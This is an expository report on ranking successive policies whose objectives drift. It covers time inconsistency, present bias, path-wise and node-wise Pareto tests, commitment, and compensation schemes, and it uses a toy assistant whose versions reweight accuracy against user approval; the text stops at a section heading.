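# Ranking successive policies whose objectives change: whose preferences count

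## What is being ranked, and who does the ranking

A policy is a standing rule for what to do, such as how a household spends its income, how a ministry sets taxes, or how a piece of software answers its users. When people replace a policy, the new one often has a different aim as well as a different method. The earlier and later objectives then give different rankings of possible futures and different verdicts on the replacement itself. Suppose that version 0, in force now, would keep a certain practice for good, while version 2, which takes over two periods later, would drop it. Neither choice is a miscalculation, because keeping the practice does better by version 0's objective and dropping it does better by version 2's.

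Someone may still want to know which sequence of versions is best, counting everything each version does. Decision theorists and welfare economists have studied such questions since the 1950s, mostly for a single person whose preferences shift over time, but also for governments and successive generations. These questions are difficult because courses of action are usually ranked by the decision maker's objective, which here changes along the way.

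In this report, a version is the policy together with the objective it acts on, and a stage is a period in which one version is in force. Objective drift is any difference between the objectives of successive versions. A version "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that its objective gives the first a higher value. The evaluator is whoever ranks the sequences, either from outside or from one of the stages.

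### An assistant in three versions

A small invented example will serve throughout. A company runs a software assistant over three stages, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and at each stage gives it one score for accuracy and one for user approval. Version 0 puts a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval. Version 1 weights them equally, at 0.5 each. Version 2 reverses the first weighting, with 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on approval. The company has three plans to choose from, with these (accuracy, approval) scores:

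| Plan | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | (9,3) | (9,3) | (9,3) |
| Shift | (9,3) | (6,6) | (3,9) |
| Compromise | (9,3) | (9,6) | (6,9) |

All three begin alike, so the choice concerns only what happens from stage 1 on. How good an outcome is depends on which version does the valuing. For (9,3), version 0 computes 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Version 1 arrives at 6 for the same pair of scores, and version 2 at 4.2. The same arithmetic for every outcome in the example gives:

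| Outcome | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9,3) | 7.8 | 6 | 4.2 |
| (6,6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3,9) | 4.2 | 6 | 7.8 |
| (9,6) | 8.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| (6,9) | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

The three versions differ only in the weights. The facts in the first table are the same under all three, and so would be the record of what users said and the number of correct answers.

### Histories, plans and payoffs

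The notation comes from *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim, 2008). A history h is everything done up to a given point, called a decision node. The starting history, before anyone has done anything, is h0. If the decision maker takes action a at history h, the next history is (h, a). The histories form a tree that branches wherever there is a choice.

A plan, written s, specifies what to do at every history, including those the plan itself never leads to. (Game theorists call this a strategy.) It has to cover those histories because a version considering a departure from the plan needs to know what its successors would do afterwards. The rows of the first table show only the path each plan produces if nobody departs from it. They become full plans if we assume that each stage delivers the scores in its own column whatever the earlier stages did.

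The function u^h represents the preferences in force at history h by assigning a number to every outcome that can still follow h. The forward-looking payoff v^h(s) is the value, under u^h, of what plan s leads to from h onwards, or the expected value if chance plays a part. Suppose each version in the example adds up its values for the current and remaining stages. Then Keep is worth 7.8 + 7.8 + 7.8 = 23.4 at h0, 6 + 6 = 12 at stage 1 after one round of Keep, and 4.2 at stage 2. The value falls both because the weights change and because fewer stages remain. Asheim also requires v^h(s) to reflect what the decision makers at later stages will actually do, even when the decision maker at h expects something else.

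When several parties have different preferences, economists usually begin with Pareto dominance. One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Versions can take the place of the parties, but the definition does not specify what each version compares. An evaluator can compare the payoffs that stages receive along the paths actually followed, or compare whole plans at every history using the preferences held at that history.

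### How one person became a series of selves

Treating a single decision maker as many goes back to Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined someone who picks the best way to spread consumption over the coming years and may reconsider at any later date. This person generally will not follow the plan, even if his means and desires turn out exactly as he expected. Strotz attributed this to the way people discount the future.

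A person may weight a future pleasure by its date or by how far off it is. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If the day matters because it is the person's birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. If the day matters little because it is months away, the weight grows each week, and it may grow faster than the weights on other dates. Let λ(t) be the weight on something t periods away. A person who plans afresh at a later date τ uses λ(t − τ) where he used λ(t) before. The old plan remains the best one in all circumstances only if the new weights are a constant multiple of the old, which requires discounting at a constant rate, with λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

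Strotz therefore described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", so the old problem of comparing different people's utilities also arises within a single life. He compared this to a family estate that has one owner at a time but no single set of wishes guiding it. The oldest of several brothers divides the estate's income each year, and each brother cares about a weighted sum of what all of them get. Everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next will take over.

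Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, turned the parallel into a model of national saving, with actual generations in place of selves, each giving its successors less than full weight. Ramsey had assumed in 1928 that each generation counts its descendants' satisfactions in full, a case that *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) discusses under the name "perfect altruism". Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, returned to the single consumer, using the Phelps and Pollak formula. By then, economists' standard procedure for such problems was to treat a choice over T periods as a game with T players, the "selves", each controlling one period.

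The same applies to governments. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, consider a government that maximises the discounted lifetime utilities of everyone now living or yet to be born. Its successors do the same at their own dates, but they disagree with it because a forward-looking government ignores the preferences of cohorts that have died. This can happen even if no official is weak-willed. The theory requires only a sequence of decision makers with different objectives, and the versions of a policy are such a sequence.

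### Time consistency and present bias

Preferences are time consistent when later preferences rank the remaining options as earlier preferences did. In the notation above, for every history h and action a, u^(h,a) must equal a positive multiple of u^h plus a constant over the outcomes that are still possible. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, use a looser condition that allows any strictly increasing transformation, because their consumers face no risk and only the order of outcomes matters. With lotteries, the size of the gaps between outcomes matters too, so the stricter condition applies. The assistant fails both conditions because a strictly increasing transformation preserves the order of outcomes, and the assistant's order changes between versions: version 0 ranks (9,3) above (3,9), version 1 ranks them equally, and version 2 ranks (3,9) above (9,3).

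Present bias is the most studied way of failing the condition. A decision maker with this bias gives extra weight to the current stage relative to all later ones. The usual formula applies an ordinary discount factor δ once for each period of delay, and a second factor β, below 1, once to every later period. The weights on the present and the periods after it are then 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If δ = 4/5 and β = 1/2, the day after tomorrow counts four fifths as much as tomorrow when viewed from today, because β reduces both. When tomorrow comes, β reduces only the later day, which then counts two fifths as much.

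Asheim uses the same two numbers for a chore that brings a loss of 1 when someone does it and a benefit of 5 one stage later. Doing it at once is worth −1 + (1/2)(4/5)5 = 1, doing it at the next stage is worth 6/5, and doing it two stages from now is worth 24/25. The best plan is therefore to wait one stage. But the calculation is the same at the next stage, so the best plan then is to wait one more.

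What happens next depends on whether the decision maker expects its objective to change. A naive one believes that its present objective will persist, so it puts the chore off, expecting to do it next time. This recurs at every stage, and it never does the chore. A sophisticated one foresees how its objective will change and plans around what it will do at later stages. If it believes that a chore left undone now will wait for two stages, it compares 1 with 24/25 and does the chore today. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, lists these two types beside a third, the time-consistent person, for whom β = 1 and the distinction does not apply.

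Selden and Wei distinguish naive from sophisticated consumers by the procedure they follow. The naive consumer uses the first-period objective to choose first-period spending, then uses the second-period objective to divide what remains. The sophisticated consumer first works out how the second-period objective would divide any given remainder, then chooses first-period spending accordingly. A resolute consumer carries out the original plan even though her tastes have changed. For logarithmic utility, and for some wider families of preferences, the naive and sophisticated consumers buy exactly the same things, so an observer cannot tell from a consumer's purchases whether she foresaw the change in her tastes.

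Foresight does not always help, either. In Rabin and O'Donoghue's *Doing It Now or Later*, naive people delay tasks with immediate costs and rush into activities with immediate rewards. Sophisticated people, who have this foresight, delay less but rush more.

Present bias is one pattern of drift, but the assistant does not have it, because none of its versions gives extra weight to its own stage. The versions use different standards for what makes an answer good, and the size of that difference does not depend on how far apart the stages are in time. A naive version 0 would plan all three stages assuming that the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, while a sophisticated one would allow for a successor that chooses with 0.2 and 0.8.

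### What kind of change it is

Drift is external if it happens whatever anyone chooses. Strotz's discounter is the pure case, since his weights change merely because time passes. Drift is induced if the choices cause it, as when a first cigarette creates the craving for a second. The notation covers both. If drift is external, all histories of the same length lead to the same way of valuing what is left, but if it is induced, that valuation can also depend on what happened along the way. Selden and Wei allow for this by writing second-period utility as U^(2)(c2, c3 | c1), where the bar means that the ranking of second- and third-period consumption may depend on first-period consumption.

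Preferences that depend on the past have not necessarily drifted. Someone may want fish on Tuesday only because she had meat on Monday. If she already ranked the week's menus that way on Monday, her preferences have not changed. Under Selden and Wei's definition, tastes have changed only if, for some first-period choice, the later ranking of the remaining options differs from the ranking that the earlier objective gave them.

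A changed objective also differs from changed information. Strotz specified that his consumer abandons yesterday's plan without having learned anything new about the future. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* likewise describes a choice as impulsive when a person temporarily prefers what is worse by her usual standards, with no new information about its value.

The assistant example shows why the distinction matters. If the company discovers that answers scored 9 for accuracy deserved 6, the value of (9,3) under weights of 0.8 and 0.2 falls from 7.8 to 5.4. Version 0 would make the same correction, so changing the practice for this reason creates no conflict between versions. If the scores stand but the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, the value falls from 7.8 to 4.2, and no amount of evidence would lead version 0 to that figure. In practice the two changes often happen together, since a new version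 may come with both new data and new weights. Applying the old objective to the new data shows how much of the disagreement remains. Better information is a good reason to trust a later judgement over an earlier one, but not on points where the versions would still disagree if both had the same information.

### Choices that come before any test

Before applying a dominance test or any other rule, an evaluator must decide what counts as a stage. Laibson divides each period into four subperiods, in which the consumer produces, receives income, consumes and rearranges her assets, and puts a single self in control of all four. For Strotz, stages depend on how often someone reconsiders his plan. Someone who reviews it only at certain dates follows the old plan in between, while for someone who reviews it continuously, each plan is valid only for an instant. In the continuous case there is no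 next stage because, as Ekeland and Lazrak point out, there is always a third planner between any two. They restore the idea of a next stage by giving each planner control over his immediate successors for a short interval, then letting that interval shrink towards zero.

When someone replaces a policy on known dates, each replacement starts a new stage. A policy that changes a little every day has no natural dividing points, and where it is divided can affect the result. Splitting stage 0 of the example into two halves with the same objective and scores doesn't affect a test that requires unanimity, but it does affect any rule that adds up or counts stages.

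The evaluator must also decide whether past outcomes count. Asheim leaves them out, using forward-looking preferences that cover only what can still happen. Strotz kept the past in his formula, partly to allow for a person who enjoys his memories, but noted that it is already fixed when anyone chooses. If values simply add up, the two conventions agree at a single history, because all the options still open share the same past, which adds the same constant to each total. They can disagree when the comparison is between stages with different pasts. At stage 2 under Keep, version 2's total is 4.2 if it looks only ahead, and 12.6 if it applies its own weights to the whole record.

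The description of a case may also leave open what causes the drift. In the example, the weights move on schedule under every plan, so the drift is external, and stage 2 has the same version whichever plan the company picks. Suppose instead that the company sets each new version's weights to match what its predecessor delivered. Keep might then preserve weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to the end, while Shift might lead to 0.2 and 0.8. The final stage would score 7.8 under either plan, but each score would come from a different version, with the objective that the plan itself had produced. "The payoff of stage 2" would then no longer refer to one set of preferences, and an evaluator would have to say whether the stage counts as one party or as two possible ones.

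A version's objective fixes its ranking of outcomes and, under risk, the relative size of the gaps between them, but it does not fix a scale. If version 2 used weights of 2 and 8 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, it would value (9,3) at 42 and (3,9) at 78, and it would make exactly the same choices as before. Pareto dominance is unaffected because it depends only on which of two outcomes ranks higher under each version's own objective. A total or an average across versions does depend on scale. The weights in the example sum to 1 for every version, so 7.8, 6 and 4.2 appear to share a scale, but that is a convention of the example. Adding them assumes that a point means the same to each version, which the versions' own choices cannot confirm.

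## Comparing payoffs along the paths that are followed

The most direct way to apply Pareto dominance to versions is to treat each stage as a party and compare how well it does under each plan. A plan s, followed from the start, reaches some history at each stage t. Let V_t(s) be the forward-looking payoff of s from that history, evaluated by the objective in force at stage t. Plan s′ has path-wise dominance over plan s″ if V_t(s′) ≥ V_t(s″) for every t, with a strict inequality for at least one t.

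For the assistant with external drift, the lists are:

| Plan | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 23.4 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Shift | 18 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Compromise | 22.8 | 15 | 8.4 |

Compromise beats Shift in every column, so the company can drop Shift without deciding whose weights are right. The test can't rank Keep against Compromise, because Keep is ahead by 0.6 at stage 0 but behind by 3 and 4.2 at the later stages. The size of the gaps doesn't matter, and a lead of 0.01 at stage 0 would also block the ranking. O'Donoghue and Rabin, quoted in Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla's *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare* (2004), complained that the criterion often fails to rank two strategies even when nearly every self much prefers one and a single self prefers the other.

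Asheim attributes this use of the Pareto criterion to Goldman's *Intertemporally Inconsistent Preferences and the Rate of Consumption* (1979) and to O'Donoghue and Rabin's later work on procrastination. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla trace it to the earlier work of Phelps and Pollak, who applied a Pareto criterion to successive generations, and find it only implicit in Goldman. Goldman had doubts about the criterion. He wrote that if a player is defined by both the date and everything done before it, different histories have different sets of players, and Pareto comparisons between them become impossible. The path-wise test avoids this problem by defining a party by its date alone.

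In the table above, sharing a date is enough to make payoffs comparable, because version 2 is in force at stage 2 under every plan and the company can still deliver any of the stage 2 outcomes whatever it did earlier. The entries 4.2 and 7.8 are therefore the same objective's values for two outcomes available from the same position. The comparison becomes doubtful if the plans lead to different versions or leave the company with different outcomes it can still deliver.

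### When the plans lead to different versions

Suppose now that the drift is induced, as in the earlier variant, so that Keep preserves version 0's weights to the end while Shift still leads to versions 1 and 2. The outcomes are the same as before, but the payoffs under Keep are not:

| Plan | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 23.4 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Shift | 18 | 12 | 7.8 |

Keep now "dominates" Shift. Yet the version in force at the end of Shift values Keep's outcome, (9,3), at 4.2 and its own, (3,9), at 7.8. The plans tie at stage 2 because two different versions each value the outcome of their own plan. Keep's lead of 3.6 at stage 1 also comes from using different versions, since version 1, with its equal weights, would value the rest of either plan at 12. Only the stage 0 comparison applies one standard to both plans, and it shows only that version 0 prefers Keep.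 The test therefore makes version 0's preference look unanimous, although the version at the end of Shift disagrees.

Under induced drift, the result also depends on each version's scale, because a different version values each plan. If version 2's weights were 2 and 8, Shift's last entry would be 78 and Keep would no longer dominate. A plan could even win a stage by producing a version that rates outcomes highly. If that version gave every outcome a 10, the plan would win that stage however badly the assistant performed.

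One could reply that a satisfied version is worth something in itself, so an evaluator may reasonably favour a plan whose later versions get what they want. That view is possible, but it needs a common scale for satisfaction across versions and a judgement about which versions ought to exist, and Pareto dominance was attractive because it seemed to need neither.

### A task done one stage later

The second difficulty can arise with no change of objective at all. Asheim brings it out with the chore described earlier, by comparing doing it at stage 1 with doing it at stage 2. From stage 0 on, the first choice gives the stream 0, −1, 5, 0 and the second gives 0, 0, −1, 5. As before, δ is 4/5, but β is now either 1/2 or 1 (no present bias). The forward-looking payoffs are then:

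| Stage | β = 1/2, done at stage 1 | β = 1/2, done at stage 2 | β = 1, done at stage 1 | β = 1, done at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With β = 1/2, the preferred date changes at every stage. The disagreement between stages 0 and 1 is real, because the chore is still undone on both paths at stage 1 and the person now reverses his ranking of the same two options he considered at stage 0. At stage 2 the paths differ. On one he has done the chore and is about to collect the 5, while on the other he still has the cost ahead of him. At stage 3 nothing remains to be gained on the first path, because he has already received the benefit, while on the second he is about to receive it. He cannot choose between these positions at stage 3.

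In the columns for β = 1, the person's preferences are time consistent. He prefers the earlier date at stages 0 and 1, the only stages at which both dates are still open, so an ordinary analysis would rank stage 1 as the better date. The path-wise test leaves the two dates unranked because it finds an objection at stage 3, where the comparison is 0 against 5. Asheim reports that O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves noted this problem in a footnote. It is a serious defect, because one would expect a criterion designed for conflicting preferences to give the usual answer when there is no conflict.

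The objection arises because a forward-looking payoff leaves out benefits already received, so a plan that brings a benefit early looks poor at later stages. Counting past benefits would fix this case. If the person at stage 3 valued the whole stream and scaled past amounts up by 1/δ for each stage, as constant discounting would suggest, he would value the earlier date at 4.69 and the later one at 3.75, the same ranking as at stages 0 and 1. But that assumes he has preferences about the past, which none of his choices could confirm.

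Asheim also objects that a test comparing stages cannot rank any two rules under which a person does the chore with some fixed probability at each stage until it is done, because raising or lowering that probability reduces the expected payoff at some stage. His proposal, node-wise dominance, keeps the Pareto criterion but compares plans at every history instead of at every date.

### Commitment when there are many stages

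Path-wise dominance can still answer the common worry that binding people to their first plan sacrifices their later selves, provided that one plan does better at every stage and the result does not depend on ignoring the past. Whether the first stage has any special claim to decide is a separate question. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) ask when the plan that is best by the preferences at stage 0 leaves every stage strictly better off than it would be without commitment. The decision makers in their models are sophisticated. Each stage values the whole path, giving full weight to its own consumption, weight β to future consumption regardless of delay, and a separate weight γ to past consumption.

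In their first model, someone plants a tree at stage 0, and from stage 1 on it bears one piece of fruit at each stage. The person can eat the fruit at once, for a utility of c−, or leave it one more stage to ripen, for a larger utility of c+. After that it rots. At stage 0 there is no fruit to eat, so the person wants always to wait. But if β is below c−/c+, the person at each later stage prefers to eat that stage's fruit at once, so without commitment they never eat ripe fruit.

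Take c− = 0.5, c+ = 1 and β = 0.4, with three decision stages and no weight on the past. Commitment produces the consumption stream 0, 1, 1, while its absence produces 0.5, 0.5, 0. The payoffs are:

| Stage | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Every stage gains. Stage 1 gains least, and it is the only stage that can ever hold out, because it gives up its unripe fruit and has no ripe one waiting from the stage before. With only two decision stages it would refuse, since it would be swapping 0.5 now for a ripe fruit worth 0.4 to it. The general condition for stage 1 to accept, with T decision stages, is

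β > c− / (T(c+ − c−) + 2c− − c+).

The right-hand side falls towards zero as T grows, so with enough stages commitment ranks higher for any positive β. If stage 1 could dictate the whole path, it would eat its own fruit unripe and make every later stage wait. Compared with that ideal, commitment lowers stage 1's payoff by c− − βc+, or 0.1 in the example, however many stages there are. Going without commitment lowers it by β(c+ − c−), or 0.2, for every stage after the second, so one such stage is enough for commitment to rank higher in the example.

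With other parameter values, commitment takes more decision stages to win. If β = 0.1, so that the future hardly counts, it takes eleven. If unripe fruit is three quarters as good as ripe, it takes six at β = 0.4 and twenty-nine at β = 0.1.

These comparisons also involve different histories. At stage 2, the person finds a ripe fruit on the tree with commitment, but without commitment that fruit is gone. The person therefore can't choose between the two situations at stage 2, just as they couldn't at stage 3 of the chore. This case differs from the chore because Caliendo and Findley prove the result for every γ below 1. Nobody's verdict depends on leaving out benefits already enjoyed, which was the problem with comparing dates for the chore.

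In their second model, the person divides a cake over T stages and has logarithmic utility. The stage 0 plan is to eat an equal share at each stage, but without commitment the person eats too fast in the early stages. The thresholds for this model are calculated, not proved. For values of β from 0.2 to 0.8, commitment dominates once there are at least four to six stages if past consumption has no weight or the same weight as future consumption, and at least eight or nine if it has full weight. The gains are very uneven across stages. With β = 0.8, an ordinary discount factor of 0.95, seven stages and no weight on the past, the person would give up 0.85 per cent of the cake for the commitment at stage 1 and 33.66 per cent at stage 7.

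This result has limits. As β approaches zero in the cake model, stage 1 wants the entire cake and can take it, so no fixed number of stages is enough. If each stage cares only about its own consumption, unanimous improvement is impossible. Caliendo and Findley also exclude naive decision makers, because a naive person expects a different future from the one he gets and it is unclear which of the two should be used to measure his welfare. They do not expect the result to hold in every setting, and in the abstract of the published version, *Commitment and welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2019), they claim only that commitment "can" dominate above a low threshold in some prominent examples. They also do not show that the stage 0 plan is the best of the plans that everyone would prefer to the uncommitted outcome, and they leave the search for the others to future work.

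The larger limit for policy versions is that they drift in a different way. In both models the stages share a view of what is good and disagree only about timing. Stages 0 and 1 have the same preference for stage 1's successors to wait, so each added stage gives the two more to agree on. The assistant's versions disagree about what counts as a good answer, and extra stages can increase that disagreement. If version 2 stayed in force for ten stages instead of one, its total would be 42 under Keep and 78 under Shift, and it would lose ten times as much from being bound to Keep.

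### Paying the stages that lose

When the test fails to rank two plans, changing one of them can sometimes remove its shortfall. Under external drift, Compromise does worse than Keep only at stage 0, by 0.6. If the company could trade one point of approval at stage 2 for one point of accuracy, delivering (7,8) instead of (6,9), the amended plan's payoffs would be 23.4, 15 and 7.8. It would then dominate Keep, because the trade gives up part of version 2's large gain for accuracy, which version 0 values. This works only if the trade is feasible and the two versions value something in common.

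Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla design a policy around this idea. Economists had argued that cigarette taxes help present-biased smokers by restraining later smoking that their earlier selves want to prevent. But a tax alone fails the path-wise test, because selves near the end of life have little future smoking left to restrain, so they pay the tax and get little or nothing in return. The remedy is to charge the early self, who wants the restraint, while still discouraging the later self from smoking.

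Their model has three periods. In period 1 the smoker may buy a licence for a fee. The licence commits her to a cigarette tax in period 2, and it also entitles her to a lump sum in that period equal to the tax she is expected to pay. The amount is fixed beforehand, so smoking less does not reduce it. Cigarettes have become dearer relative to everything else while her income has been made good, and she smokes less and saves more. To a first approximation her welfare in period 2 is unchanged, and a small extra payment in period 3 tips the balance so that both later selves strictly gain. The period 1 self gains too, and will pay for it. With β and δ used as above (the paper has the two letters the other way round), the value of a slightly higher tax to her is

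βδ²(1 − β) × (harm avoided in period 3 from less smoking + benefit in period 3 from more saving).

The factor 1 − β is zero for someone without present bias, so that person would decline the licence. A voluntary scheme would therefore sort smokers by whether they want restraint, which a general tax cannot do.

The qualification "to a first approximation" matters. After a sizeable tax and an exactly matching lump sum, the period 2 self ends up with a combination of cigarettes and other goods that she could have bought at the old prices but did not choose. She is somewhat worse off, and the extra payment has to cover that loss. The calculation for period 2 also takes her inherited savings and addiction as given. If the period 1 self paid the fee by saving less, the period 2 self would start out poorer, and compensating her fully would cost more. These are reasons to set the payments generously,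 but they do not defeat the scheme.

Enforcement is harder, because in period 2 the smoker would like to keep the lump sum and dodge the tax. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla answer that the government knows what it paid out and can see afterwards what it collected. In their model, a fine in period 3 equal to the unpaid tax cancels the gain from cheating, and any further penalty makes cheating a loss. Naive smokers still wouldn't buy the licence, because they see nothing in it worth paying for. A naive smoker who was made to follow a sophisticated smoker's path could find at the end of her life that she had done better, but she would have turned that path down when it was offered.

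### Compensation that nobody pays

Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, drops the requirement that the payment be made. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Rasmusen applies this compensation test to one person's earlier and later selves. Suppose a later self would pay $20,000 for an earlier self to give up a vice that the earlier self values at $5,000. A ban alone passes the compensation test but fails the Pareto test, because the earlier self loses. A ban with a suitable payment from the later self to the earlier one would pass both.

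His model also has three stages, with the same income at each. At stage 1 the person may smoke, for a gain of 1 then and a loss of α at stage 2. He can save at interest rate r but cannot borrow, and he is impatient enough to save nothing. Under these assumptions a ban passes the compensation test whenever α exceeds 1 + r. With r = 0.2, β = 1/2, δ = 4/5 and α = 1.5, the person smokes at stage 1 if there is no ban. He would stop for a payment of about 0.92 from his stage-2 self, who would pay that to avoid a loss of 1.5. The critical value 1 + r does not depend on β, so a ban can pass even for someone whose preferences are time consistent. Conventional welfare analysis would not justify a ban for such a person, because it uses only his first-stage preferences.

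Rasmusen explains why this result is fragile. If the person can borrow freely, the first self spends all three incomes and the last self has nothing left to pay with. The ban can then pass only if there is present bias, in which case the first self pays. The verdict thus depends on which self controls the money and which has the right to decide about smoking.

Saving causes a different problem, because a person at stage 1 who is already saving for stage 2 values money equally at both stages, at the margin. A payment back from stage 2 is worth nothing extra to him, so it won't persuade him to stop. The case for a ban disappears with constant discounting, and with present bias it survives only for a narrow range of α, because the first self may still be willing to pay.

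Oddly, this means the earlier self might accept $3,000 from a stranger to give up smoking but refuse the same sum from his later self, because he would rather the later self kept it. His concern for the later self then prevents the bargain that would help it. Rasmusen therefore prefers a test, which he names after the economist Alfred Marshall, of whether the winners would pay an outside planner more for the change than the losers would pay to prevent it. This avoids the problem of who pays whom, but it means giving up any claim that all the selves could be made to agree.

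He also doubts that hypothetical compensation justifies anything. Smith has a dog and would prefer a cat, Jones has a cat and would prefer a dog, and neither wants both because the animals fight. An exchange would please both men. But if Smith sends his dog over and Jones sends nothing back, both are worse off than before.

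## Comparing plans by each stage's view of its own future

In Asheim's definition of node-wise dominance, plan s′ dominates plan s″ if

v^h(s′) ≥ v^h(s″) for every history h,

with a strict inequality for at least one. To run the test, an evaluator goes to each decision node in turn, including nodes that neither plan would ever reach, and works out which plan does better from there on by the preferences in force there. The two sides of each comparison therefore share a past, an objective and a set of remaining options. In the path-wise test they need share only a date.

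The node-wise and path-wise figures are the same in the assistant example with external drift, because all histories of the same length lead to the same version and each stage can deliver the same scores whatever came before. Compromise therefore still dominates Shift, and Keep and Compromise remain unranked. The two tests can give different answers when the plans put a stage in different positions.

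### From outcomes to plans

By stage 2, an outcome such as "he does the chore at stage 1" has either happened or become impossible, so it cannot be assessed from every history. Asheim therefore turns each date for the chore into a plan, which can be assessed from any history. The first plan is to do the chore at stage 1 or, if it is still undone after that, as soon as possible. The second is to wait at stage 1 and do the chore as soon as possible from stage 2 on.

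These rules lead to different futures only from the start and from stage 1 with the chore still undone. From every other history they prescribe the same actions, so they tie. This removes the awkward comparisons between different histories at stages 2 and 3. If β = 1, the earlier date is preferred at both remaining histories, so it dominates. If β = 1/2, the earlier date is preferred at the start and the later date at stage 1, so the test gives no ranking, which is reasonable because the two stages' preferences conflict.

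*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) gives a more extreme case in the footnote that Asheim cites against the path-wise test. A person can do only one of two tasks. The first requires no sacrifice and yields a benefit of 1 in every later period. The second requires an enormous sacrifice and yields 1.01. Doing the second task is absurd unless she hardly discounts the future. Yet once she has made the sacrifice, every later stage is better off by 0.01 than it would have been with the first task, so the path-wise test does not rank the first task above the second, even if her preferences are time-consistent. Neither task can be undone, so those later stages have nothing to decide. The result of the node-wise test therefore depends only on the histories where she has yet to choose, and the first task is better at all of them.

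With time-consistent preferences, a plan that is best at the start can also be best at every later node, so the node-wise test selects the same plan as an ordinary analysis would. Asheim counts this as a main advantage of his criterion.

### What naivety costs

Asheim's model of partial naivety shows how much it matters that payoffs reflect actual rather than expected behaviour. At each stage the decision maker believes that his present preferences will persist to the next stage with probability p, though in fact they never persist. He is sophisticated if p = 0 and fully naive if p = 1. As long as p is below 1, he can attribute each change to bad luck and keep believing in the same p.

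Suppose he follows the same rule whenever the chore is undone, and let q be the probability that he does it at once. (Asheim allows q to stand for the decision maker's belief about his own conduct, so nobody needs to toss a coin.) What he most wants is to do the chore at the next stage. He therefore expects to do it then for certain if his preferences persist, and with probability q if they don't. The total probability he puts on doing it at the next stage is

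x = p + (1 − p)q.

Without β, the chore is worth −1 + (4/5)5 = 3 at the stage when he does it. If he doesn't do it at the next stage, he faces the same situation one stage later, so the value of waiting, measured from the next stage and without β, is V = 3x + (4/5)(1 − x)V, which gives V = 15x/(1 + 4x). Seen from today, waiting is worth (1/2)(4/5)V = 6x/(1 + 4x).

Doing the chore now is worth 1. The two are equal when x = 1/2. If x were higher he would always wait, and if it were lower he would always act at once. He cannot plan to act at once every time, because then x would be 1 and waiting would be worth 6/5. So for any p below 1/2 the model settles where x is exactly 1/2, which means

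q = (1/2 − p)/(1 − p).

Once p reaches 1/2, his belief that his preferences will persist is enough by itself to make waiting attractive, and q is 0.

To find what he really gets, we replace the imagined x with the true probability q. The value at any history where the chore is undone is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6q/(1 + 4q). Some results are:

| p | q | Average wait | Value he expects | Value he gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
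| 0 | 1/2 | 1 stage | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 2 stages | 1 | 19/21 |
| 2/5 | 1/6 | 5 stages | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | never does it | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | never does it | 6/5 | 0 |

If the test used expected values, the fully naive person would rank best, although he never does the chore. If it uses the values the person actually gets, each increase in p up to 1/2 makes him worse off, and further increases change nothing. Asheim proves this for every combination of costs, benefits and discount factors where doing the chore now is better than never doing it, and doing it at the next stage is better still.

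The ranking is complete because every history with the chore undone presents the same problem, so one number describes them all. Once he has done the chore, he has nothing left to choose and all plans tie. Naivety is therefore worse by the present-biased preferences of every stage that still has a decision to make. An evaluator does not need to correct those preferences first, though Asheim observed in an earlier version of the paper that naivety would still rank as worse without the present bias.

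The path-wise test cannot reach this verdict for the first two rows. Averaging over what may have happened by each date, the expected payoffs are:

| Stage | q = 1/2 | q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

From stage 2 on, the more naive person appears to do better only because he is more likely to have the benefit still ahead of him. The path-wise test does rank q = 0 last, because someone who never does the chore gets 0 at every stage.

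O'Donoghue and Rabin instead model partial naivety as a fixed mistake about one's future β. Suppose a person's true β is 1/2, but she believes it will be 3/5 from the next stage on. If she expects to follow a fixed-probability rule, Asheim's formulas imply that she expects to do the chore with probability 7/8 at each later stage. This is above 1/2, so she waits now and at every later stage. Any overestimate of β, however small, has the same effect, so behaviour jumps from q = 1/2 to q = 0. Asheim designed his own version partly to avoid this jump.

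However, the jump depends on the fixed-probability rule, and O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly exclude such rules as unrealistic. In their main analysis, a person has definite dates in mind. With a believed β of 3/5, she expects to do the chore at every second stage if it is still undone, and she actually does it at stage 0 or stage 1. She puts it off forever only if she believes that β will exceed 5/8. But they prove that, however slight a person's naivety, there is some task she will never do.

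### A commitment that the bound stage regrets

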